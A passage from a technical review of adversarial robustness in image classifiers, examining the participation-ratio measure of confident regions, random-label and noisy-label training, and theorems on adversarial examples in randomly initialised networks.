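The other estimate divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest, giving a ratio μ. In a d-dimensional set, the share of samples with a ratio below μ is 1 − μ⁻ᵈ, so the median ratio is about 1.03 in 24 dimensions and 1.005 in 150. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with d. These estimates were still rising at a million samples, so they are lower bounds.

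For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the most robust networks it was about 250, and for natural images of a single class about 10. The neighbour method gave about 150 for the most robust networks and 24 for natural images. Across 18 networks, dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, where robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255.

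The figures for individual classes show that the relationship is uneven:

| Robust accuracy of network | Participation ratio for some classes |
|---|---|
| 43.21% | 1,397 (dogs) to 3,016 (frogs) |
| 60.04% | 289 (horses), 307 (dogs) |
| 71.07% | 80 (deer), 133 (dogs), 140 (horses) |

The network in the first row withstands attacks on 43% of images, while a standard network withstands almost none. Yet its set for frogs still has a ratio of 3,016, barely lower than the standard network's. A large gain in robustness doesn't seem to require a low dimension in every class, even among these networks.

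The second prediction also held. The average squared distance from a random image to the set was about 600 where the dimension was lowest, and fell towards zero as the dimension rose. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. More robust networks again had lower ratios.

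Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a written description. As a control, they used a prompt of random letters, which describes nothing. They still found images that CLIP confidently matched to it. These images looked like noise, as did those they found for "a photo of a bedroom". Confident regions full of noise therefore don't depend on the network having learned a concept. This fits the idea that the regions are far too large, but the sampling method might also produce noise whatever the prompt.

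### What the participation ratio measures

A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so any input above the threshold has a small neighbourhood of inputs that are also above it. The set of inputs above the threshold therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, even in the most robust network. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly a particular sample, which here starts as noise, spreads over the available directions.

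Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that the result also depends on sample size. For N images of pure noise with D pixel values, the expected ratio is about D / (1 + D/N). A million noise images would have a ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size. Both are very close to the figures for standard networks, so the sampling procedure probably hardly changed the noise it started from.

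This is still informative because it means a tiny change to almost any noise image makes a standard network confident that the image shows a truck. But the distance measurements also show this, so the two predictions test nearly the same thing. Starting from plain-colour images, which vary only in their amounts of red, green and blue, could give a very different ratio. If tiny changes were enough for those images too, the ratio would be close to 3 for the same network and class.

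In robust networks, the procedure has to change the image much more. Uniform noise has a total variance of 3,072/12 = 256, so a squared distance of 600 is enough to overwrite most of it. The ratio then falls if different starting points lead to similar images. Some samples from the most robust networks look like horses, dogs or deer, and their mix of coarse and fine detail is closer to that of photographs. Adversarial training has therefore changed these networks, but the change may come from smoother gradients that lead every starting point in similar directions. The results don't establish that low dimension protects these networks.

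The comparison with natural images is also uneven, because those images are all photographs, whereas a network's set includes every image it would accept. People can recognise a cat under noise, so a comparable set for people would include noisy images too. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, adding independent noise of the same strength would raise the participation ratio of natural images from 10 to about 40. This is still far below 3,060, but it is closer to the ratios of the most robust networks.

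*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, gives a participation ratio of about 260 for single CIFAR-10 classes, but 10 is more credible. A ratio of 260 would mean that the most robust networks already match natural images. The same study found that about 98 directions explain 90% of the variance, which would limit the ratio to 98 / 0.9² = 121, so 260 can't be a participation ratio as defined above.

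### A robust classifier with a high-dimensional region

Besides reporting a correlation, Salvatore and colleagues suggest that a network can't be robust unless the dimension of its confident regions comes down to that of human concepts. Their 18 CIFAR-10 networks can't settle this, because none of them is linear, untrained or trained on random labels, and their CLIP and ImageNet experiments don't add such a control. Of these controls, a linear classifier is the easiest to work out by hand.

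Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem is suitable. Only the right half of each 10,000-pixel image matters. Let m be the average brightness of that half, and let the classifier's score for "white" be 20(m − 0.5). An all-white right half then gives a score of 10, or a probability of over 99.99%. The classifier is at least 90% confident that an image is white when the score is at least ln 9 ≈ 2.2, or when m is at least about 0.61.

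The confident region is the part of a half-space that lies within the limits on pixel values, and it has all 10,000 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues' procedure would brighten the right half of each noise image by about 0.12 and leave the left half unchanged. With enough samples, the participation ratio would be above 9,900. By this measure the classifier is as badly misaligned as a standard deep network, but an attacker has to change the black pixels by 0.5 to alter its answer.

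Distance from noise is an unreliable guide here too. The squared distance to the confident region is about 60 from a typical noise image but about 1,860 from an image whose right half is black. Noise has an average brightness of 0.5, so it lies near the boundary between the classes, while the real images are far from that boundary.

The region also occupies less than 10⁻¹⁵⁰ of the volume of the input space, because the average of 5,000 random pixels almost never reaches 0.61. A set can therefore have nearly full dimension and almost no volume. Salvatore and colleagues argue that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, but this depends on how far the set extends in each direction, and in this example the set's limited extent in a single direction accounts for its small volume.

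Defenders of the explanation could reply that a person asked whether the right half is light or dark would also accept a lot of noise. The human and machine regions would then both have a high dimension, so the classifier would be aligned. This reasonably defends the idea that robust classifiers must agree with people about which images belong to a class. But it gives up the claim that robustness requires a low dimension, so the explanation can no longer rely on dimension alone.

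The same classifier shows how confidence can distort the measurement. Dividing all its weights by five lowers the score of an all-white right half to 2, or a probability of 88%. No image now reaches 90%, so the confident region is empty, although the classifier is as robust as before.

### A different measure, with the opposite trend

Fort and colleagues measured the dimension of confident regions by cutting through the input space with random flat slices. In three dimensions, a line and a plane usually meet but two lines usually don't, because two flat sets usually meet only if their dimensions add up to at least three. By the same reasoning, if a d-dimensional slice is just large enough to meet a region in a D-dimensional input space, the region has about D − d dimensions. For each slice, they started at a training image from another class and searched within the slice for an input that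 the network assigned to the target class with at least 50% probability.

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network again had regions of more than 3,000 dimensions. But this time, networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random pixel noise and to 15 common image corruptions. Fort and colleagues chose random noise partly because earlier research had found that it helps predict adversarial robustness.

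The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Fort and colleagues neither trained networks adversarially nor attacked them. Their measure also depends on how wide a region looks from the starting image, whereas the participation ratio depends on how a sample spreads. However, we can't assume in advance whether higher dimension goes with more or less robustness. Shuffled labels gave lower-dimensional regions as well, even though Cubuk and colleagues' shuffled-label network was vulnerable.

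For a two-class linear model with no limits on its inputs, almost any straight line eventually enters the confident region. The slicing method would therefore estimate that region to have about D − 1 dimensions, whether the model's smallest successful perturbation was large or tiny. Neither measure can distinguish a robust linear classifier from a fragile one.

### Differences between public models

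Most robust networks that researchers can download come from RobustBench, a leaderboard of more than 120 models that uses AutoAttack and also accepts results from stronger attacks on particular models. In a copy of its CIFAR-10 table from about 2024, in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, the top model has 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.07% robust accuracy at 8/255, so it still fails on more than a quarter of images under attack. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network had 45.8% robust accuracy under a weaker attack.

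Public models are convenient controls, but they differ in much more than robustness. Two entries in the same table have almost equal robust accuracy, 60.27% and 60.04%. One is a WideResNet-34-10 trained with ten million synthetic images. The other is a shallower WideResNet-28-10 trained with different extra data, and its clean accuracy is 1.6 points higher. A correlation across such models could reflect any of these differences.

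Model size and extra training data probably can't explain Salvatore and colleagues' trend. Highly robust models tend to be large and to use extra data, but in Fort and colleagues' experiments, wider networks and larger training sets both led to higher dimension. If the same is true of the participation ratio, size and data would work against the trend.

The difference in confidence between robust and standard networks is a more serious problem. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust ImageNet networks are typically 60% to 70% confident on images they classify correctly, while standard networks often exceed 85%. Using the same 80% threshold for both therefore selects ordinary inputs for a standard network but unusually extreme ones for a robust network. A fairer comparison might set each network's threshold at its own median confidence on correctly classified test images, and then check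 whether the ranking changes.

The sampling procedure also varied with robustness, because Salvatore and colleagues sometimes had to add noise or momentum to make it work, mostly for the more robust models. It still failed for one class in each of two robust networks, and they left out models with gradient masking because sampling them would have taken too long. Added noise is unlikely to have created the trend, since it would tend to raise the participation ratio, but the effect of the other changes is harder to predict.

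### Training at graded strengths

A better test trains one architecture on the same images with several values of ε. A researcher might use 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, with five random seeds each. The explanation then has to predict how much the supposed cause changes at each step, as well as whether the strongest network has less of it than the weakest. Architecture and data can't account for differences between the networks because they stay the same. Fort and colleagues' robustness experiments used a similar design to vary width, with 15 seeds at each of 11 widths.

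Clean accuracy and confidence will still change with ε. To control for accuracy, the researcher can add ordinary networks and stop training each one early, when it reaches the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained counterpart. If an ordinary network stopped at 87% had the same participation ratio as an adversarially trained network at 87%, the ratio would reflect accuracy rather than robustness. To control for confidence, the researcher can multiply each network's logits by a constant chosen so that all the networks have the same average confidence.

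It also helps to include a network that is robust without adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues note that rounding every MNIST pixel to black or white gives similar robustness. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can't change the rounded value of any pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8, and most MNIST pixels do. If a supposed cause of vulnerability shrinks in adversarially trained networks but not in networks that round their input, the shrinkage may be a by-product of the training method.

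Even a smooth graded series does not show whether low dimension makes a network robust or robustness lowers its dimension. To find out, a researcher would have to change the dimension in some other way and then attack the network. One option is to average the predictions of several independently trained networks, which Fort and colleagues found lowers the dimension of confident regions, more so with larger groups. Another is to train an ordinary network with an extra "none of these" class for random noise, which should push its other regions away from noise. If such a network had a much lower participation ratio but was as easy to fool as before, dimension measured from noise would not be the cause of vulnerability.

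## Networks trained on random or noisy labels

Cubuk and colleagues' shuffled-label MNIST network had adversarial examples, with an exponent of 1.2, even though it had no non-robust features to rely on. But such a network has to memorise its labels, so interpreting this result requires knowing whether memorising itself causes vulnerability and how much it contributes to vulnerability in ordinary networks.

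### Building the network

The construction comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*:

1. Give each training image a class drawn at random. (Some researchers shuffle the existing labels instead, which keeps the number of images in each class the same.)
2. Keep these labels fixed throughout training, so that there is something to memorise.
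3. Train with the usual settings until the network fits nearly every label.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small Inception network on CIFAR-10 with random labels. It reached 100% training accuracy but only 9.8% test accuracy, which is chance level. With the true labels, its test accuracy was 85.8%. On ImageNet, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million randomly labeled images. The researchers didn't have to change the learning rate to fit random labels, and training took only a few times longer than with true labels.

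Papers report label noise in different ways. With ten classes, a label drawn uniformly at random is correct a tenth of the time, so "15% random labels" means that about 13.5% of the labels are wrong. Converting each study's figure to the share of wrong labels makes their noise levels comparable.

The ordinary network also has to be trained with the same settings as the random-label network. AlexNet fitted random labels without a weight penalty but failed to converge with one. Data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image, raises a similar problem. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, left it out because it gives the network information about which images belong together. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) argues that most random-label studies omit augmentation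 and so give an incomplete picture of memorisation in practice. Using or omitting augmentation is defensible if the choice is the same for both networks.

### What the network still learns

A network trained on random labels can share its architecture, its close fit to the training data and the statistics of its training images with a network trained on real labels. The image statistics influence the weights that the network learns. Maennel and colleagues studied the principal components of small image patches, which are the directions in which the patches vary most. They proved that, for normally distributed inputs, training on random labels aligns the first layer's weights with these directions on average. They found the same alignment in networks trained on CIFAR-10, with both random and real labels. They suggest that it also occurs with real labels because a patch of 3×3 pixels gives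 almost no information about the class.

Training on random labels can help a network learn other data faster. Maennel and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 other images. It learned the second set faster than a new network did, even after they scaled its weights back to their original size. With a different initial weight scale and number of random classes, the pretrained network learned more slowly because its later layers had become too specialised.

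An ordinary network and a random-label network may have similar early filters, because those filters depend on the images and not on the labels. If both networks are vulnerable, the cause could lie in those filters.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's usefulness as an average over the whole data distribution, so patterns that fit random training labels by chance do not count as useful. For example, if a linear model uses 3,072 pixel values to fit 50,000 random labels of +1 or −1, its output will have a correlation of about √(3,072/50,000) = 0.25 with those labels, but zero correlation with new random labels on new images. A defender of non-robust features could extend the definition to patterns that fit only the training set, but the explanation would then be about memorisation.

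### Which images to attack

Researchers have to attack these networks on their training images, because the answers on new images are arbitrary as well as mostly wrong, and there is no correct answer for an attack to overturn. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same random CIFAR-10 labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, they disagreed increasingly as training went on, while each became more confident.

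Training images become less vulnerable to adversarial examples if training continues. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that the number of training images with an adversarial example nearby first rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to the loss, which keeps pushing images away from the decision boundary even after the network classifies them correctly. The same random-label network can therefore look fragile or fairly robust, depending on when training stops.

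A network trained on random labels and one trained on true labels aren't fully comparable even if both are stopped at the same training accuracy, because random labels take longer to fit. Attri and Guth found that the number of passes through the data needed for 95% training accuracy is about a + b/n, where n is the number of images. For the full CIFAR-10 training set, their values of a and b give about 12 passes with true labels and 36 with random ones. A careful comparison would include two networks trained on true labels, one stopped at the same accuracy as the random-label network and the other trained for the same number of passes.

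### Random labels compared with real ones

In an early direct comparison, Arpit and colleagues found that small perturbations could change the predicted class of a much larger share of validation images for a CIFAR-10 network trained on random labels than for one trained on real labels. They counted an image if its predicted class changed somewhere within an L∞ distance of 0.3, which they describe as unnoticeable on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Their attack adds random noise to repeated gradient-sign steps so that it doesn't get stuck where the gradient is zero. They didn't need correct labels because they compared predictions before and after the attack.

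Part of that gap may come from the choice of images. Validation images follow the patterns that the ordinary network has learned, but they are unfamiliar to a network that has only memorised its training data. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) found that networks are much more stable near their training data than far from it, and that random labels raise the average sensitivity of a network's output probabilities to small changes in the input. However, this average measures the response to random changes rather than to the worst-case changes that attacks search for.

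*APEX* (2026) measures how much noise it takes to change a network's prediction. When the noise was in the network's internal activations, the amount needed fell steadily as the share of random labels rose, but the amount needed in the input image showed no consistent trend. A researcher who tested random-label networks only with noisy images could easily miss a difference that an attack would reveal.

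Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, compared a ResNet50 trained on real CIFAR-10 labels with one trained on permuted labels, and found the second easier to attack. The test used an unusual attack. It looks for a single perturbation P that, added to many images at once, sends each to its own randomly chosen class. The attack minimises the average loss

(1/n) Σᵢ L(Xᵢ + P, cᵢ*)

where cᵢ* is the target class for image Xᵢ. Fort ran it for 500 steps on 128 images. For a perturbation of a given size, the attack succeeded on more images in the random-label network.

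Fort also offers a rough model in which one perturbation can control about log N / log C images, where N is the number of separate class regions near each image and C is the number of classes. Controlling 20 images in a ten-class problem would then require about 10²⁰ regions around each. Under this model, a network trained on random labels divides the input space more finely. This doesn't imply that it has a higher adversarial error at 8/255, because an attack on a single image needs only one wrong region within that distance, and some of Fort's perturbations were much larger than 8/255. The experiment also covers only one architecture, and it should be repeated with ordinary PGD and several random seeds.

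If the result holds up, it is further evidence against the idea that a network's vulnerability rises with the dimension of its confident regions. Fort and colleagues found in their slicing experiments that training on shuffled labels lowered this dimension.

### Adversarial training on random labels

A network can memorise random labels and still resist attack on the memorised images. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. They compared Mądry and colleagues' PGD training with a variant called TRADES, which minimises

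L(f(x), y) + β · max KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

KL measures how much the network's probabilities for the perturbed image x′ differ from those for the original x, and β was 6. With true labels, PGD training and TRADES both reached almost 100% training accuracy on clean and attacked images. TRADES did so again with random labels, but PGD training failed to converge.

TRADES uses the label only in its first term, the loss on the clean image, so the network can memorise clean images first and become robust to attacks on them later. PGD training trains the network to predict the random label on attacked images from the start. Dong and colleagues found that its gradients then change abruptly after tiny changes in the weights. When they began with the loss on clean images and gradually replaced it with the loss on attacked ones, PGD training converged too.

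Robust memorisation is possible because training images are far enough apart. Two images with different labels can both be robust to perturbations of up to 8/255 if at least one pixel value differs by more than 16/255. The vulnerability of ordinary random-label networks on their training images therefore comes from how standard training memorises, not from memorisation itself. Dong and colleagues measured robustness with ten-step PGD, so a stronger attack might find more errors.

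The TRADES network would also make a useful control when paired with a standard network trained on the same random labels. Both memorise the labels and neither has predictive features, but the TRADES network is much more robust on the training images. Any proposed cause of vulnerability in random-label networks should therefore differ between the two.

### Partly wrong labels

With only some labels wrong, a network can still classify new images well, so researchers can measure adversarial error on test images as usual.

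Sanyal and colleagues built a two-class problem by copying two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1, adding random pixel noise to each copy, and mislabeling some of the 4,000 training examples. When the pixel noise was weak, the copies were so alike that the network couldn't fit the wrong labels, and it made few errors even under attack. When the noise was stronger, the network used it to tell the copies apart and fitted every label. With a pixel-noise variance of 1, test error stayed close to zero over a range of label-noise rates while adversarial error rose steeply.

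Most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images in the network's last hidden layer, as the theory predicts. After 20 training steps the network had learned the two digits but had not yet fitted the wrong labels, and it had far fewer adversarial examples than after 160 steps. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the rise in error alone.

Their claim that robust training ignores noisy labels is less convincing. They randomised 15% of the labels in MNIST and trained one network normally and another adversarially. The normally trained network fitted every label, while the adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 had been randomised. But 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images is 9,000, of which about 8,100 would have had a wrong label. The adversarially trained network therefore fitted about seven-eighths of the wrong labels, which agrees with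 Dong and colleagues' finding that robust networks can memorise.

### Black and white squares

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, describes an even simpler dataset. Each CIFAR-10-sized image is entirely black (every pixel −1) or white (every pixel +1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel. A tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear rule that checks whether the average pixel value is positive withstands L∞ perturbations of up to 0.9.

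Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it had fitted 99.9% of the labels. A perturbation of 0.01 could then change its prediction on almost every test image. After one pass through the data, before it had fitted the noisy labels, the network had been robust. The vulnerability requires both label noise and pixel noise. Without pixel noise, all white images would be identical, and no classifier could give them different labels.

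A much simpler memoriser would behave in a similar way. Consider a classifier that stores all 10,000 images and gives each input the label of the nearest one in Euclidean distance. Two stored white images differ by about 0.067 per pixel, or 205 in total over 3,072 values, and their squared distance is about 20.5. To move a stored image closer to a mislabelled neighbour than to itself, an attack needs

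ε ≈ 20.5 / (2 × 205) = 0.05

A new white image is almost equally far from every stored white image, so its nearest correctly labelled neighbour and its nearest mislabelled one are at almost the same distance. An ε of roughly 0.001 is usually enough to change which is closer. Nakkiran's perturbation of 0.01 would therefore fool this classifier on nearly all new images and on none of the stored ones.

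The calculation suggests that memorising noise in many dimensions can produce this kind of fragility without any property specific to deep networks. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier, which tilted when it had to memorise noise images, supports this. The calculation also means that attacks on training images can badly understate how fragile a memorising model is away from those images, so researchers using partly wrong labels should attack both training and test images.

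Nakkiran argues that the squares have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. He says Ilyas and colleagues' own definition is too loose to settle the matter, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that the squares show overfitting can cause adversarial examples. They say they never meant that non-robust features are the only cause, which is the claim the squares refute.

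### How much of ordinary vulnerability is memorised noise

Sanyal and colleagues' theorem assumed that the data fall into dense balls, each containing a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, doubt that real image datasets are like this, and prove a version without the assumption. Take a region that holds a share μ of the data and that N balls of radius ρ/2 can cover. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training examples m satisfies

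m ≥ (8N / μη) · log(2N / δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least μ/4 at perturbation size ρ. (Here adversarial error includes mistakes on clean inputs.)

The theorem is general but far too weak to explain the experiments. N can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and Paleka and Sanyal estimate that MNIST would need more than 10⁷⁸⁴ images at ρ = 0.2, whereas the effect already appears with 50,000. A better proof cannot close the gap without further assumptions, because they construct a problem in d dimensions where some classifier fits 1.01ᵈ noisy examples and is still robust almost everywhere. With 3,072 inputs, that would be about 2 × 10¹³ examples.

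Such a classifier gives the wrong answer only in a tiny region around each mislabelled example. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that real networks are instead wrong across wide regions just off the data, so one wrong label makes many nearby images vulnerable. This again suggests that how a network memorises matters more than the fact that it does.

The kind of label noise also affects robustness. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 that people had relabelled, with about 9% of the labels wrong. A network that fitted all these labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. Random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few others nearby, so fitting their wrong labels makes fewer images vulnerable to attack.

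This is strong evidence against memorised noise as the main cause of vulnerability in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. If human errors in 9% of the labels make little difference to vulnerability, the mistakes in the original labels probably don't account for much of it. Sanyal and colleagues themselves say that ordinary networks are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would make them.

### Separating memorisation from predictive features

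Random-label networks are vulnerable without non-robust features, but ordinary networks could still be vulnerable because of them. The power law that both kinds of network follow can't show whether they are vulnerable for the same reason, because almost any classifier follows it.

Two controls can help to separate non-robust features from memorised noise:

| Control | Expected if memorised noise is the main cause | Expected if non-robust features are the main cause |
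|---|---|---|
| Graded noise, from 0% to 100% wrong labels | Little adversarial error without noise, then a steady rise | Substantial adversarial error even without noise |
| Early stopping, before the network fits the wrong labels | Low adversarial error that rises as it fits them | High adversarial error as soon as it classifies new images well |

Arpit and colleagues trained networks with 20% to 80% of the labels randomised and found that noisier training sets gave more images with an adversarial example nearby. The networks reached their best validation accuracy before they had fitted the noise, and the number of vulnerable images then increased greatly. Memorisation therefore adds vulnerability in these networks, but the increase doesn't measure how vulnerable they already were.

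To measure the effect of label noise, researchers can compare each network trained on noisy labels with one trained on clean labels for the same number of passes, since longer training changes margins even without noise to fit. They can attack both networks at every stage of training, using images that both classify correctly. The difference in vulnerability is the effect of the noise, and any vulnerability in the clean-label network needs another explanation. Clean labels don't rule out memorisation, though, because a network may memorise unusual images that are correctly labelled.

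*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that could address this. The method gives every training image a second, random label and adds a small output layer trained to predict that label from the network's internal activations. The rest of the network trains on the true labels as usual. In an ImageNet network, the added layer learned to predict about 70% of the random labels, which is possible only if the activations identify individual images. Adding a penalty for the layer's success reduced its accuracy to chance.

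Becker and colleagues didn't attack these networks, but doing so would be a good test of whether memorisation contributes to ordinary vulnerability. If it does, the penalty should make a network more robust. The researcher would have to apply it at every layer, because a penalty on the last layer alone shifted memorisation to earlier ones. A second network should receive the same penalty with random labels that change on every pass. It then has nothing to memorise, so any robustness it gains must be a side effect of the penalty.

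Testing whether adversarial examples transfer between networks could also help tell the causes apart. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared non-robust features. Two networks that have fitted the same random labels from different starting weights don't share such features. A researcher could make adversarial examples for one network from training images, on which the two agree, and count how often they also fool the other, using random noise of the same size as a baseline. Attri and Guth's finding that such networks disagree on unseen images suggests that transfer would be low. If transfer were as high as between ordinary networks, shared predictive features would not be necessary for it either, and the early filters that Maennel and colleagues found would be an obvious candidate for the cause.

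## Untrained networks with random weights

Networks trained on random labels still learn from images, so the images can shape their weights. An untrained network removes that influence too, because its weights are random, leaving only the architecture, the distribution of the weights, and the number of inputs. If a tiny perturbation still changes the network's answer, neither non-robust features nor memorised labels are necessary for that kind of fragility.

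Theorists have proved that most untrained networks are this fragile, as long as they are not too deep. It is much harder to show that trained networks are fragile for the same reason.

### What "adversarial" means without correct answers

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three definitions of an adversarial example x′ made from an input x. The model's prediction for x′ must differ from its prediction for x in the first, from the correct class of x′ in the second, and from the correct class of x in the third. For an accurate classifier and a small perturbation, the three definitions are nearly equivalent. An untrained network's predictions are correct only by chance, so only the first definition is useful for it.

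*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) defines an adversarial perturbation as one that changes the sign of the network's output and is much shorter than the input. This definition is weaker than the usual one because the network's original answer was arbitrary and the attack does not make the network less accurate.

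The theorems apply to any input, whether a photograph or pure noise, that is fixed before the weights are drawn at random. If an attack has a 95% chance, over the draw of the weights, of succeeding on each fixed input, it succeeds on an average of 95% of the images in any collection. The results therefore need no assumptions about natural images.

### Why one gradient step is enough

Bubeck and colleagues study a network with d inputs and k hidden units:

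f(x) = (1/√k) Σₗ aₗ · ReLU(wₗ·x)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each aₗ is randomly +1 or −1, and the entries of wₗ are normally distributed with variance 1/d, so wₗ has length about 1. The input has length √d. The sign of f gives the class. The argument has four steps.

1. **The output is small.** Each wₗ·x is a standard normal number, and ReLU leaves it with a mean square of ½. The k terms have random signs, so they mostly cancel, and after division by √k the output is typically about √½ = 0.7 in size.
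2. **The gradient is about as long.** It is the sum of aₗwₗ/√k over the units that are switched on, which is about half of them. Their directions are random, so their squared lengths add up to about ½, and the gradient's length is also about 0.7.
3. **The gradient hardly changes over a short step.** A step of length 1 in a fixed direction changes each wₗ·x by only about 1/√d. With 3,072 inputs this is 0.018, which switches about 0.6% of the units on or off and changes the gradient by about a tenth of its length.
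4. **A short step therefore changes the sign.** The required distance is roughly the output divided by the gradient's length, or 0.7/0.7 = 1. The input has length √d, so the perturbation is about 1/√d of the input.

The third step is the hardest to prove because the attack's direction depends on the weights. Bubeck and colleagues handle this by bounding how much the gradient can change, for all short steps at once.

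For an input with 3,072 dimensions, 1/√d is 1.8%. In this linear approximation, the distance to a sign change is distributed like the absolute value of a normal variable, so a perturbation of less than 1.2% of the input's length can change the sign for half of all inputs, and one of less than 3.5% can do so for 95%. If the pixels are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and we ignore the limits on pixel values, FGSM with ε = 8/255 would change the sign for about 98% of inputs. The density of these distances is also positive at zero, so the power law with an exponent of 1 holds here as it does for random logits.

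Bubeck and colleagues present their theorems as support for Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. On this account, an untrained network is fragile for the same reason as a random linear function, in which the small contributions of the input coordinates mostly cancel for a typical input but add up under attack.

### The theorems and their assumptions

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) gave the first of these results. It covers fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. Many small gradient steps lead to an adversarial example at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d from an input x of dimension d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

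Bubeck and colleagues removed the need for narrow layers, but only for networks with one hidden layer. They also showed that a single gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. For inputs of dimension d, their ReLU theorem requires more than about d·log²(d) hidden units, and fewer than a number that grows almost exponentially with a power of d.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the one-step result to any fixed number of layers, provided no layer is exponentially wider than another. The paper also proves that some limit on depth is necessary. If the number of layers grows as a suitable power of the input dimension, a random ReLU network computes almost the same output for every input, and so has no adversarial examples. Random weights and a high input dimension are therefore not sufficient for vulnerability.

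The remaining limits on width left open whether extremely wide networks might be more robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, showed that they are not. Their proof covers a broad class of activation functions and any width that grows with the input dimension. It requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, instead of in every direction around the input. They add that the scale of the input matters for some activation functions. If units switch on only above a threshold and the input is very small, every unit stays off and a small perturbation does not change the output.

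All of these networks are fully connected, whereas most image classifiers are convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) covers this case with a different argument. A random first layer has no preferred direction, so rotating the input has the same effect as drawing new weights. If the activation function is odd (σ(−t) = −σ(t)), negating the input negates the output, so half of the rotated inputs fall in each class. In high dimensions, almost every point on a sphere is very close to any set that covers half of it. Nearly every input is therefore close to one that the network puts in the other class.

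This argument does not use linearity, so a random network need not be nearly linear to have adversarial examples. Near-linearity does help explain why they are easy to find, which Daniely's proof does not, because it gives no method for finding them. The result holds at any depth for odd activations but requires a fixed depth for ReLU.

The size of Daniely's guaranteed perturbation depends on how many values the input has at each position. For a colour photograph, which has only three, the formula gives a perturbation with a larger norm than the image, so the theorem is informative only for inputs with many values per position. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) reduces the guaranteed distance to about ‖x‖ divided by the square root of the total number of input values, and shows that one gradient step reaches it with a probability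 of at least 95%. However, this result requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, and limits how much the number of channels can grow from layer to layer. Ordinary image networks, which go from three colour channels to dozens in their first layer, fit these conditions poorly.

### Random networks compared with trained ones

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved that adversarial examples can't be much closer than this. For random networks with extremely wide layers, the distance from an input to the nearest change of class is, with high probability, at least about 1/√n times the input's norm, where n is the input dimension. Up to logarithmic factors, this bound holds for L₁, L₂ and L∞ distances and for almost any mix of convolutional, fully connected and pooling layers.

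The constant in the theorem is very loose, as De Palma and colleagues acknowledge. For an image of 3,072 uniform random pixels, the formula gives even odds of safety only for perturbations up to about 0.008% of the image's L₁ length. Their experiments give better evidence of the actual distances. For each input size, they attacked 200 random residual networks on 10 random images each, and the median relative distance was closely proportional to 1/√n from about 100 inputs upwards.

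Like linear and trained networks, random networks resist noise better than attacks. De Palma and colleagues' bound for a single direction implies that, at least in networks without pooling, a perturbation with 6% of the image's L₂ length has at most a 10% chance of changing the answer if its direction is chosen without looking at the weights. An attack typically needs a perturbation less than a third as long.

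De Palma and colleagues then trained networks with the same design to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, or to separate two arbitrary groups of five CIFAR-10 classes. All the networks reached at least 98% training accuracy. Training on MNIST hardly changed the median L₁ distance for real digits but reduced it for random images. Training on CIFAR-10 reduced the distance by about a factor of three for both real and random images.

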